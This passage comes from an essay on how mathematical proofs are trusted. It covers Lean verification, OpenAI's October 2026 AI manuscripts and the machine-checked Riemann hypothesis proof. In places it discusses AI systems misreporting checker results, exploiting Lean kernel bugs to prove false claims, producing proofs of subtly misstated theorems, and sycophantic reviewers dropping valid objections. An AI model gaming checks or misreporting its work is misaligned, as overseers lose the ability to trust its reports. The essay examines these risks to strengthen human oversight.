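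By 2019 Lipton had mixed feelings about the paper. A colleague of an anthology's editor had wanted to leave it out of the book for "polemical overreach". Lipton now emphasized explanation, and his best example was Maryna Viazovska's proof about sphere packing in eight dimensions. Several people understood it within days, and within a week she and four others had adapted the method to 24 dimensions. Lipton wrote that her proof needed no correctness checks, though the 2026 formalization provided them anyway. Such quick reuse is evidence that a proof is right, because people who adapt a method to a new case have to rethink each step they carry over.

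### Criticism that improves the question

De Millo and colleagues took part of their theory from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics whose book *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) tells the history of one theorem as an argument in a classroom. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that if a solid with flat faces has *V* vertices, *E* edges and *F* faces, then *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. Critics later produced solids for which this is false:

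| Solid | *V* | *E* | *F* | *V* − *E* + *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Square picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Cube with a smaller cubical cavity inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |

The teacher in Lakatos's classroom gives a proof due to Augustin-Louis Cauchy. We imagine the solid as a hollow rubber surface, cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a table. With one face gone, we only need to show that *V* − *E* + *F* = 1 for the flat network. We draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. Then we remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a vertex and a face, so the total again stays the same. The last remaining triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

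The students find two kinds of counterexample. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) calls them *local* if they refute a step of the proof and *global* if they refute the theorem. One student removes a triangle from the middle of the network, which removes a face but no edge or vertex, so the total changes. This refutes the step as stated but not the theorem, because the prover can always remove triangles from the outside in a suitable order. The picture frame refutes the theorem itself. It also refutes the proof's first step, because it can't be stretched flat with one face cut out.

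Mathematicians could respond by defining "polyhedron" to exclude the frame, which Lakatos calls *monster-barring*. They learned more by asking why the frame gave 0. For a closed surface in one piece with *g* holes through it, and faces without holes, *V* − *E* + *F* = 2 − 2*g*, so a frame with two openings gives −2. The apparent counterexample to Euler's formula thus led to a way of counting holes, a discovery worth more than the original theorem.

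A proof assistant would have required Cauchy to define "polyhedron" before starting. If his definition had allowed the frame, his argument would have failed at the flattening, and he would have learned of the gap before publishing. If his definition had excluded the frame, the proof would have passed, and he would still have needed critics, because the certificate would have given no sign of anything interesting outside the definition. But the example favors critics, because "polyhedron" was a vague word in 1750 and many of the terms in modern conjectures are not vague. The definitions behind the Riemann hypothesis, for instance, had been stable for a very long time when an AI proved it.

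### How much checking acceptance involves

The geometer William Thurston gives the fullest insider's account of this process in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). As a graduate student, he found that people in a field quoted theorems that nobody had written down and knew that certain published theorems were false. When he doubted something and asked, somebody could explain it. He concluded that mathematical knowledge is mainly in the minds of a community, with documents as support. He thought people were poor at checking proofs for formal correctness but quite good at detecting their weak points.

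His example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts had accepted as basically correct because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The journal received the essay in October 1993. That December, Wiles announced that one step, which a referee had queried, was incomplete, and he and Richard Taylor repaired it the following September. The experts were right about the ideas and the theorem, but any who thought Wiles already had a proof were wrong.

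Thurston's own work shows how few people may have checked a result that a community believes. He proved that a large class of three-dimensional spaces, called Haken manifolds, break up into pieces with standard geometries. Mathematicians quickly began to quote the theorem. By his account, they relied on the available documentation, their experience with him, and the opinions of experts to whom he had explained the proof at length. He mailed notes to about 1,200 people, but few worked through the harder sections until much later. So most people who used the theorem trusted a few experts, who had tested it by questioning Thurston.

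Thurston's essay was a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used his programme as an example of the dangers of announcing results before full proofs. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget that he was defending the integrity of his own work. Jaffe and Quinn's *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* (1994) complained that he had steered the discussion away from the reliability of the written record. Trust in Thurston turned out to be well placed, but they had a point, because a mathematician who didn't know him or his circle had little basis for that trust.

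Thurston also admits that one case went badly. Early in his career he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and wrote them up in a formidable style that assumed a lot of background. Within a couple of years people were advising students to stay out of the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thinks plenty of interesting questions remained, but people left because the papers were hard to learn from and there seemed to be no credit left to win. By 1994 the theorems were still in the library, but most of the community that could use them had gone, and few mathematicians understood what he and his colleagues had known.

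### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 problems across many fields. The model that wrote them proved theorems very quickly and wrote in a formidable style. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems to try, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that the company had formalized 300 of the main results in Lean, while DeMillo and Lipton put the number of machine-verified papers at 162. The company's own notes warned of possible errors in the rest, as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*.

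Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. By 8 October, OpenAI had revised more than a dozen others.

DeMillo and Lipton call the release "industrial pollution" of mathematics and say that it was unprompted. The second charge needs qualifying because, according to the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), OpenAI had approached several mathematicians in September about an outside advisory board. They instead set up AGMAI, an independent, unpaid group whose members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (OpenAI, 2026), the company says that it drew on the group's advice about how to publish. Such advice does not replace the scrutiny of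 the proofs that DeMillo and Lipton find missing.

The number of manuscripts matters less than it seems, because mathematicians can ignore most of them. They already did so in the 1970s, when they were producing about 550 theorems a day by Ulam's estimate of 200,000 a year. A specialist cannot so easily ignore a paper that claims to settle the main open problem in their field.

DeMillo and Lipton make three objections to relying on machine-verified proofs. The first and strongest, which they call *specification*, is that somebody has to translate a conjecture into a formal statement, and if an AI gets a boundary case wrong, it may produce a flawless proof of a different or trivial claim. They report that mathematicians have had to spend days on the definitions before starting the proofs. This objection repeats the 1979 argument that has survived and adds the example of Euler's picture frame.

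Their *regress* objection is that the checker itself needs checking. To believe a Lean proof, they write, a mathematician must trust the model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the version of Lean and the people who wrote the kernel. The model's reasoning doesn't belong on this list, because the kernel checks only the finished proof. A withdrawn manuscript counts against the kernel only if the kernel had accepted its proof. The other items are fair, and real bugs in Lean give them some force. But when a correspondent named Harvey Abramson raised the same objection in 1979, De Millo and colleagues replied that his point was technically correct but did not necessarily make verification meaningless, which is still a sensible answer.

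Under *utility*, DeMillo and Lipton grant that the formal statement is right and the proof has no errors, and ask what use the proof is. In their view, a proof is useful when other people use its techniques to solve new problems. If a graduate student can't learn anything from a manuscript, they consider its utility "effectively zero".

This overlooks people who need the conclusion but not the technique. Thurston noticed that mathematicians sometimes want an accepted result just so they can quote it. The Riemann hypothesis is a good example, though DeMillo and Lipton's November 2026 paper still treats it as open. The paper compares Riemann's original conjecture with the modest feat of raising the proportion of zeros known to lie on the critical line from 40% to 60%. That same month an AI proved that all the non-trivial zeros lie there. Mathematicians had long been proving theorems that begin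 "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". In 1976, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if it is, the number of primes up to *x* differs from a standard estimate, li(*x*), by less than √*x* · log *x* / (8π) whenever *x* is at least 2,657. Anyone can now use that bound unconditionally without reading the formal proof.

DeMillo and Lipton are right that Riemann's conjecture shaped number theory in a way that an unreadable proof will not. They have shown that an unread proof lacks one kind of value, but not that it has none. An overseer who wants to know whether a program can crash does not need the proof to be elegant or to introduce a new technique.

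They end by proposing that an AI company present one theorem of its choice at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts almost any reasonable abstract for a talk. The company would send a representative to explain the result, defend its definitions and answer questions from the audience. It would be risking its reputation, as a human author does.

This would test whether anybody at the company understands the result well enough to defend the formal statement, which a kernel can't check. It is a weak test of correctness, and DeMillo and Lipton don't offer it as a certificate. Thurston describes the usual audience at a mathematics talk as lost within five minutes and silent for the remaining fifty-five, so a confident speaker could present a false proof without being challenged.

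### When the readers are AI systems

In 1979, De Millo and colleagues assumed that readers get bored. An AI system will read 20,000 lines of verification if asked, and it can restate them, look for counterexamples and try to generalise the result. So AI systems could in principle give a dull proof the treatment that De Millo and colleagues thought it would never receive. Whether this would justify confidence in the proof depends on features of human communities that AI systems don't automatically share.

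The readers have to be capable of disagreeing. The Japanese and American topologists learned something from the third group because it had worked separately. Five copies of one model may all make the same mistake, a *shared error*, and their agreement then adds little. Suppose each reviewer misses one wrong proof in five. If the misses are independent, all five reviewers miss the same wrong proof about three times in 10,000. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all five share, they all miss one wrong proof in ten, and adding a hundred more copies would not help. A model trained to be agreeable could do worse if it gives up a correct objection as soon as the author pushes back.

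Reputation is harder to reproduce. People trusted Thurston because he had backed up his claims for years and stood to lose by making a false one. A model can have a track record, but the record belongs to a particular version, and further training may change the behaviour that earned it. It is also unclear what a model loses when it is wrong. DeMillo and Lipton put the penalty on the company. This gives the company a reason to be careful, but gives the model one only if the company builds it into training. Mathematicians could also question Thurston, which is largely how they came to believe him. Outsiders could not question the model behind the October release because OpenAI had not made it available. They had the manuscripts and ten summaries of its reasoning.

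Finally, reuse has to be able to expose errors. In the October release it spread one, when two manuscripts inherited a faulty construction from a third. Reuse reveals a mistake when the new result contradicts something people know on other grounds, as when Euler's formula gave the wrong value for the picture frame. If one model writes the original paper, the papers that build on it and the reviews of all of them, there may be no independent knowledge for the mistake to contradict. An overseer would do better to have a different system rederive the result from the problem alone, or to test its consequences against calculations that the first system had no part in.

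## The case for combining them, and whether anyone must understand the proof

A third view is that machines should certify that the steps of a proof are valid, while people check that the formal statement matches what they meant to ask, explain the result and decide how much it matters. Thirty years after De Millo and colleagues attacked program verification, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan argued for this division in *Social processes, program verification and all that* (2009). They agreed that mathematics is a social activity but thought a community of mathematicians could use formal verification as one of its tools.

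### Certifying and explaining

Asperti and colleagues take their main idea from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. Since Euclid, a proof has had to both certify that a theorem is true and explain why. A proof assistant separates these two functions, because it can certify a proof that explains nothing. De Millo and colleagues had described a proof as a message between mathematicians. Asperti and colleagues accept that people need the message, but see no reason why the same text should also certify the theorem.

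The 1979 paper had dismissed formal certificates partly because of their length. It estimated that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures, starting from set theory, would take about two thousand pages. Asperti and colleagues reply that nobody has to start from set theory every time, because a proof assistant checks a lemma once and later proofs can cite it. The saving grows quickly when lemmas build on one another. In a chain of eleven lemmas where each uses the one before it twice, writing out the last proof in full would take 1,024 copies of the first lemma's proof, while the checker needs only one.

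They also argue that some long proofs are unavoidable. Suppose a computer could compute, from the length of any provable statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof. It could then decide whether any statement has a proof by trying every possible text up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for all statements, so no program can compute such a maximum. Some short theorems therefore have only enormously long proofs, and a community that accepted only readable proofs would have to do without them. But we can't tell from the argument which theorems these are, so a theorem whose first proof is unreadable may still have a short proof that nobody has found.

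Lakatos worried that formal languages could freeze a science in its current state. Wrong proofs such as Cauchy's can lead to discoveries, and a checker that merely rejected them would lose those discoveries. Asperti and colleagues therefore want mathematicians to use the checker while working out a proof, as programmers use a compiler, so that a rejection prompts them to rethink the idea. They were imagining a person writing the proof. When an AI system writes it, the rejections go to the AI, and people may see only the version that passed.

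### Tao's five stages

Tao divides the work further, into five stages, in his August 2026 essay. *Generation* produces a proof, *verification* establishes that it is correct, and *exposition* makes it clear to other mathematicians. During *digestion*, they accept the result and use it in their own work, while referees and editors help decide what deserves attention. *Canonicalization* is the slowest stage, in which mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one and put it in textbooks. Paul Cohen's forcing had reached this stage by the time graduate students were learning it as routine.

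Mathematicians rarely had to separate these stages before, because anyone who solved a hard problem had usually understood it and could teach the method to others. The number of solved problems was therefore a fair measure of overall progress. Tao invokes Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. AI companies have financial reasons to target the number of solved problems, and their systems can now produce a verified proof without the understanding that used to come with it.

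AI systems can also write expositions, but Tao warns that these can be too smooth. Human-written proofs tend to contain signs of where the hard steps are, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. A polished AI text can make the routine steps and the hard ones look equally easy. Tao learned to think like the analyst Jean Bourgain by struggling through his papers, with great frustration, as a young man.

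Tao's rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would regard a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a machine has verified it. "Incomplete" is the right word if it refers to the stages after verification, but it does not mean the theorem is in doubt.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Three months later, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was generated and verified with almost no exposition. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 after working on it with Claude. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that he published only the Lean code because Claude's attempts at a readable version came to more than 250,000 pages. The code was no easier to read. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that its 17 million lines contain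 around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe an ideal fluid, came first because people could read it. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which add viscosity, came second because its strategy was clear but its text still needed work, and the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last.

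Eight days earlier, on Xena, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. As *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them, a reader should ask whether the theorem written in Lean means the same as the ordinary one, whether Lean can compile the code, whether that theorem is really what the code proves, and whether the proof relies on a kernel bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in a joint statement on 21 November, about 21 hours after Andrew Sutherland's computers finished compiling the code.

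People had to judge whether the formal statement matched the Riemann hypothesis. Under Mathlib's short definition, which Sutherland reproduces, if s is a complex number at which the zeta function is zero, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The negative even numbers are the "trivial" zeros, which the hypothesis has always excluded. The definition writes them as −2(n + 1) rather than −2n because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, the same detail that caused the error in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It excludes s = 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, although Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

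Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped it to suit their argument. De Millo and colleagues had asked for this kind of independence between a program and its specification. Other formal statements have not been vetted in advance like this. Buzzard notes that a recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib.

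A consequence of the proof gives further evidence that Lean's definition of the zeta function is right. Maier reports that volunteers combined the proof with existing Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Robin's inequality is the claim that for every whole number *n* above 5,040, the divisors of *n* add up to less than *e*^γ · *n* · log log *n*, where *e*^γ is about 1.781. The inequality fails at 5,040 itself, where the divisors add up to 19,344 and the bound is about 19,237. Anyone who knows what a divisor is can understand this inequality without looking at Lean's definition of the zeta function. If that definition were badly wrong, it would be surprising for the proof to yield Robin's inequality.

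Compiling the code required a large computer but no mathematical judgement. Dozens of people did it and obtained the same exported file, which contains the complete proof in a form that checkers can read. The export also makes checking safer, because it is only data, whereas compiling a stranger's code runs parts of it, and malicious code could interfere with a checker.

Checking that the code proves the theorem as stated was also mostly mechanical. An author could cheat by declaring the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and proving it in one line, or by replacing Mathlib's definition of the zeta function with an easier one. Sutherland's log rules out both. The five main theorems, which include a version of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions, depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and all 8,322 Mathlib files match the official copies byte for byte. People then wrote a short file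 that states the theorems and imports only Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly those statements.

To rule out a kernel bug, Sutherland ran several checkers. These had accepted the proof by the evening of 20 November:

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | 175,187 compiled modules (files) | Accepted all of them |
| lean4lean | The same modules | Accepted all of them, but five needed a second run with a higher step limit |
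| nanoda | The exported proof | Accepted it in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
| con-leche | The exported proof | Accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |

Somebody still had to interpret the results. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, had declined to check the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. Sutherland recorded this as a missing feature, not a rejection. The newer con-leche is unlikely to have accepted the file simply because it was more lenient, since it comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem, and nanoda had also accepted the file.

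The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported file, but Maier writes that this run was still going on the morning of 22 November. If he is right, the statement was slightly overstated, though the kernel had already accepted every compiled module. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all six kernels in Lean's official comparison tool accepted it the next day, after five hours.

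Claude had also worked on both sides. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, and so did Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo. This would have been a serious weakness if Claude had been refereeing a written proof, because it could have repeated its own mistakes. But here Claude started other programs and recorded their output, and nanoda's result did not depend on Claude's opinion of the mathematics.

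Claude could still have misreported a result, and anybody who only reads Sutherland's page has to trust that it didn't. But Sutherland also published the logs, the exported proof and a digital fingerprint for each file, so a sceptic can confirm that the files are the same and rerun con-leche without using Claude. The rerun takes about 50 gigabytes of memory and a few minutes. An overseer can let an AI system check its own work as long as somebody else can repeat the checks this easily, and occasionally does.

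### Is accepting the proof an appeal to authority?

A week before the Riemann proof appeared, Benjamin Friedman complained that believing Lean is an appeal to authority. His complaint fits that proof even better than the October manuscripts he was writing about, because nobody can turn to a paper instead of Lean. On Proofs and Prompts he describes proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic, and he grants that Lean automates the sceptic. He objects that people learn something by being sceptics themselves. For example, someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle in three places will fail, and the failure will convince them that no such line exists. Someone who only heard that Lean had verified this would believe it without seeing why.

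The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised a similar problem in 1979, after Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem. He argued that mathematicians had always expected a person to be able to survey a proof, or go through all of it. Nobody could do this with the computer's part of the new proof, a check of nearly two thousand configurations (Gamburd 2026, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*). Tymoczko concluded that belief in the theorem depended partly on evidence that the computer was reliable, as belief in a laboratory result depends on the instruments.

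Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematician named Simon, who proves many theorems in the ordinary way and earns everyone's admiration. Simon then starts to justify new results only with the words "Simon says", and the other Martians accept them. Tymoczko thought that "the computer says" has the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable than the Martians have for Simon.

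An AI system with a strong record and no explanation closely resembles Simon, but Simon never supplied a certificate. If he had handed over a Lean file with each announcement, the Martians could have stopped taking his word for it, though they would have had to trust a checker instead. Tymoczko is right that this means trusting a physical machine, but a person who takes a year to check a long proof by hand also relies on memory and notes, which are physical too and more error-prone.

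John Hardwig, another philosopher, questioned whether depending on others is a defect. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) he discussed a physics experiment whose report had 99 authors, none of whom had the expertise to do all the work. If knowing something requires having all the evidence for it, nobody knew the result. Hardwig thought it more sensible to say that people can know things through evidence that others hold. Most mathematicians rely on others in this way when they use a theorem with a long proof from another field. Friedman can reply that the physicists at least had all the evidence between them, each understanding a part, whereas much of the Riemann proof was understood by nobody when people accepted it.

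In 1998, Tyler Burge argued that people are entitled to accept what they hear and understand unless they have a reason to doubt it, and that this entitlement extends to a computer's report of a proof. On his account, a mathematician can therefore know a theorem from a computer proof without first studying the computer's reliability. But language models often make false claims confidently, which is a reason to doubt an AI system when it merely says it has proved something. Burge's argument gives better support for relying on a kernel's check of a proof, though known kernel bugs are some reason for doubt there too.

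The most useful idea for this case comes from Kenny Easwaran, who argued in 2009 that mathematicians want proofs to be *transferable*. An expert who works through a transferable proof is convinced by the proof alone, without having to trust its author. He contrasted such proofs with the Miller–Rabin test, a randomised test for prime numbers, which checks a number by doing a calculation with a second number called a base. A prime passes with every base, while a composite number passes with at most a quarter of them, so a composite has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing with ten randomly chosen bases.

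A reader can repeat every calculation in the published test and still be fooled, because the author may not have chosen the bases at random. For example, 2,047 is 23 × 89, but it passes with base 2 because 2¹⁰²³ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2,047. This is because 2¹¹ = 2,048 leaves remainder 1, and so does any power of it, including (2¹¹)⁹³ = 2¹⁰²³. An author who wanted 2,047 to look prime could report this base and leave out the others.

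A Lean proof has no such weakness. Alpöge and Claude may have tried a million approaches and shown only the one that worked, but that is no reason to doubt the proof unless it exploits a bug. In this respect the proof is transferable, although the recipient needs a proof checker and can't verify it by hand.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, say that mathematicians prize proofs because a reader can in principle check them without trusting anyone. They also want proofs to be intelligible, and they think the Riemann proof fails as a proof because people can't understand it. But being checkable and being intelligible are separate virtues. When Thurston's colleagues accepted his theorem on Haken manifolds, they had an intelligible argument, but most of them relied on a few experts who had questioned him. With the Riemann proof, an outsider can run the check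 today but can't follow the argument. De Toffoli and Duede can reserve the word "proof" for intelligible arguments, but that doesn't affect whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

The charge of appealing to authority is partly right. Someone who believes a headline about the proof relies on the journalist and on the people who checked the proof. Someone who runs con-leche relies on its code, the computer and the experts who vetted the definition. But neither person has to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic, who had the most to gain.

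The record so far favours this kind of reliance. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed retracting, whereas several without one had failed. But the record is short, and Buzzard had pointed out that nobody had yet asked his questions about many of the certificates in OpenAI's October release.

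### Knowing that a theorem holds and knowing why

Gamburd accepts that a certificate can establish a result, but he is troubled by the loss of understanding. He quotes Henri Poincaré's remark that to understand a theory, one must know why its path was chosen as well as that the path is free of obstacles. Gamburd ranks proofs from those that a person can take in whole to those that nobody has followed. The Kepler proof relied on a computer more than ordinary proofs do, but Thomas Hales could still explain his strategy to a colleague. Before the Riemann proof appeared, Gamburd predicted that AI provers would produce unreadable proofs, because their training mainly rewards passing the checker, which accepts readable and unreadable proofs alike.

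The first week after the Riemann proof suggests that understanding can follow a certificate, at least in part. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into fourteen components and outlines how they fit together:

1. Number theory supplies an upper bound on certain sums over the primes, which holds throughout some arbitrarily late stretches of the number line.
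2. A zero to the right of the critical line would push one of these sums above the bound somewhere in such a stretch, so there are no zeros to the right.
3. The non-trivial zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line, so there are none to the left either.

The project had Lean check the last two steps separately, with the bound as an explicit assumption, so a reader can learn how the proof ends while taking its hardest part on trust. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page working guide, with the help of three AI systems, that goes further back into the argument. It reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, but does not itself prove any of them outright. Asperti and colleagues wanted roughly this arrangement, in which people write the explanation and can leave gaps because the certificate covers them. But on 22 November, according to Maier, nobody could explain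 the whole proof, including Alpöge.

An overseer who wants to use a theorem exactly as stated doesn't need to know why it is true, but the reasons become important when the overseer wants to go beyond the statement. Suppose a proof that a library won't crash covers only single-threaded programs, and an engineer wants to use several threads. The proof guarantees nothing about that case. Somebody who knows why the library is safe may see at once that the argument depends on only one thread writing to a buffer at a time. The engineer could also ask an AI system for a new proof without the single-thread assumption. If new proofs are easy to get, overseers will need explanations less often than mathematicians do. But if the attempt fails, the overseer won't know whether the library is unsafe with several threads or the AI just didn't find a proof.

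Overseers also need reasons when there is no certificate, as with most plans and recommendations. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) explain how understanding supports belief in an ordinary mathematical argument. One wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation, but if the argument has a clear strategy that deals with each main difficulty, a reader can expect to repair a local mistake. Experienced mathematicians also get an early impression of whether a proof is sound, which Klowden and Tao call its "smell".

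They warn that AI systems weaken this test, because developers design them to produce text that looks like a correct argument. A fluent explanation of a plan is therefore weak evidence that the plan is good. An overseer can learn more by using the explanation to make a prediction. If the explanation is that a schedule works because two deliveries never overlap, the overseer can move one so that they do overlap and check whether the schedule fails as the explanation implies.

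### Where the three views part

Supporters of all three views could accept the Riemann proof because it was an unusually favourable case. Experts had already vetted its famous statement, and dozens of volunteers set aside other work to check the proof. Supporters of the three views disagree when these conditions are missing.

The two sides disagree about whether people can reliably check the *statement* being proved. Those who rely on formal proof expect that people can read the few definitions that matter, even when they can't read the proof. De Millo and Lipton expect people to overlook errors in those definitions, especially if an AI system wrote them. On the combined view, a community should vet the statement. This is practical for the Riemann hypothesis but much less so for the specification of ordinary software that only one company uses.

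The dispute about *checkers* is over how dangerous a prover that looks for bugs would be. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining faults in Lean to prove something false, although he saw no sign of this in the Riemann proof. Breitner, who wrote con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try this without being told to. If a checker that has itself been proved correct can prevent such exploits, the old objection that somebody must check the checker becomes much weaker.

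Social verification works only if reviewers catch a good share of errors and don't all miss the same ones. The disagreement about reviewers therefore depends on error rates that philosophical arguments can't establish. The combined view also relies on reviewers, since they must still check the formal statement and its interpretation. They have less to check, because they no longer have to find errors in the proof itself, such as a wrong sign on page 90, but any mistake they make about the statement will carry the authority of a verified proof.

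The two sides differ most over trust in a reasoner as a whole. A certificate for one of Claude's proofs does little to help someone decide whether to follow Claude's advice on something else. Supporters of social verification would judge the system by its record and by how it responds to questions. Supporters of formal proof would prefer a theorem about the system itself, such as one showing that it will never take certain actions, if anyone can state and prove one.

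## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Before anyone can prove a claim formally, somebody has to translate it into a formal statement. The kernel checks only what comes after that step, so a valid proof can prove the wrong thing. Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how natural the mistake can look. Here ∀ means "for all" and ℕ means Lean's natural numbers:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
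```

This formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is false only because ℕ includes 0, so adding the conditions a > 0, b > 0 and c > 0 fixes it. Without them, an AI prover will find no proof and may report that it has refuted the theorem. Either outcome would soon lead people to recheck the statement.

A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove gives no such warning. Suppose the translator remembers to exclude 0 but writes that for all a, b and c there is *some* n ≥ 3 with aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. If a³ + b³ ≠ c³, then n = 3 works. If a³ + b³ = c³, then a and b are both smaller than c, so a⁴ + b⁴ < c(a³ + b³) = c⁴, and n = 4 works. Lean would accept this proof, and its author could truthfully report that Lean had checked a theorem named `FermatsLastTheorem`. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* calls the result of such an error "a theorem that is true and off target".

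Lean's conventions cause other mistakes. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to translate statements from university textbooks. One statement is that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. In the textbook, the matrices are implicitly invertible. Mathlib defines an "inverse" for every matrix, using the zero matrix when no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the conditions in the AI's translation but does not contain the identity.

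People also make mistakes when they write formal statements. In *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, a discussion of OpenAI's work, Bailey (2022) spotted a formal statement that had f where it needed g. Rute (2025) pointed out that a widely used version of miniF2F, a set of formal problems for testing AI provers, had many false statements and many *vacuous* ones, whose assumptions contradict each other so that any conclusion follows. One research paper had included a proof of a misstated problem, which embarrassed its authors.

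### What the Lean code in OpenAI's release proves

OpenAI's October 2026 release shows how easily readers can assume that a certificate proves more than it does. On Xena, Buzzard writes that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and that in around 38 cases, or 13%, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard considers the corollary impressive. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) suspects the same of a paper on the homotopy hypothesis. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard has the impression that it published some formalizations before they were complete.

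Anybody who knows Lean can spot a missing theorem by reading the statement. Smaller differences are harder to find. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the written results and their formal counterparts "diverge in subtle or significant ways". *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this systematically, though he had no reason to expect failures.

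Published counts of the Lean-checked results seem to conflict, partly because they refer to different things. TechSpot reports that the release has 722 papers, which OpenAI sorted into 372 groups. The figure of 162 that DeMillo and Lipton use also appears in Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026).

| Figure | Date in 2026 | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 162 | 8 October | Papers verified in Lean, out of 722 | Actu Alt Plus |
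| 42%, or about 156 | 10 October | Problems with a complete Lean certificate, out of 372 | Leech and colleagues |
| About 45%, or about 325 | 12 November | Papers with some Lean code, out of 722 | Xena |
| 290 | 12 November | Theorems with Lean code, including the 38 or so whose code omits the main theorem | Xena |

The two October figures probably describe the same set of complete certificates, since they are so close. The November figures are larger because they include partial formalizations, and perhaps also because OpenAI had promised to add more. There are more papers (about 325) than theorems (290) because some problems have more than one paper. Subtracting the 38 leaves about 252 theorems whose code at least states the main result. None of these figures shows how many of those statements a competent person has compared with the paper, which is what an overseer would most like to know.

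### Definitions that nobody has checked

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem says every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the *sporadic groups*. The formal statement is short, but its file imports more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library. According to Xena, around 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the statement means, including definitions of most of the sporadic groups, which Mathlib does not yet define. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He thinks by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it.

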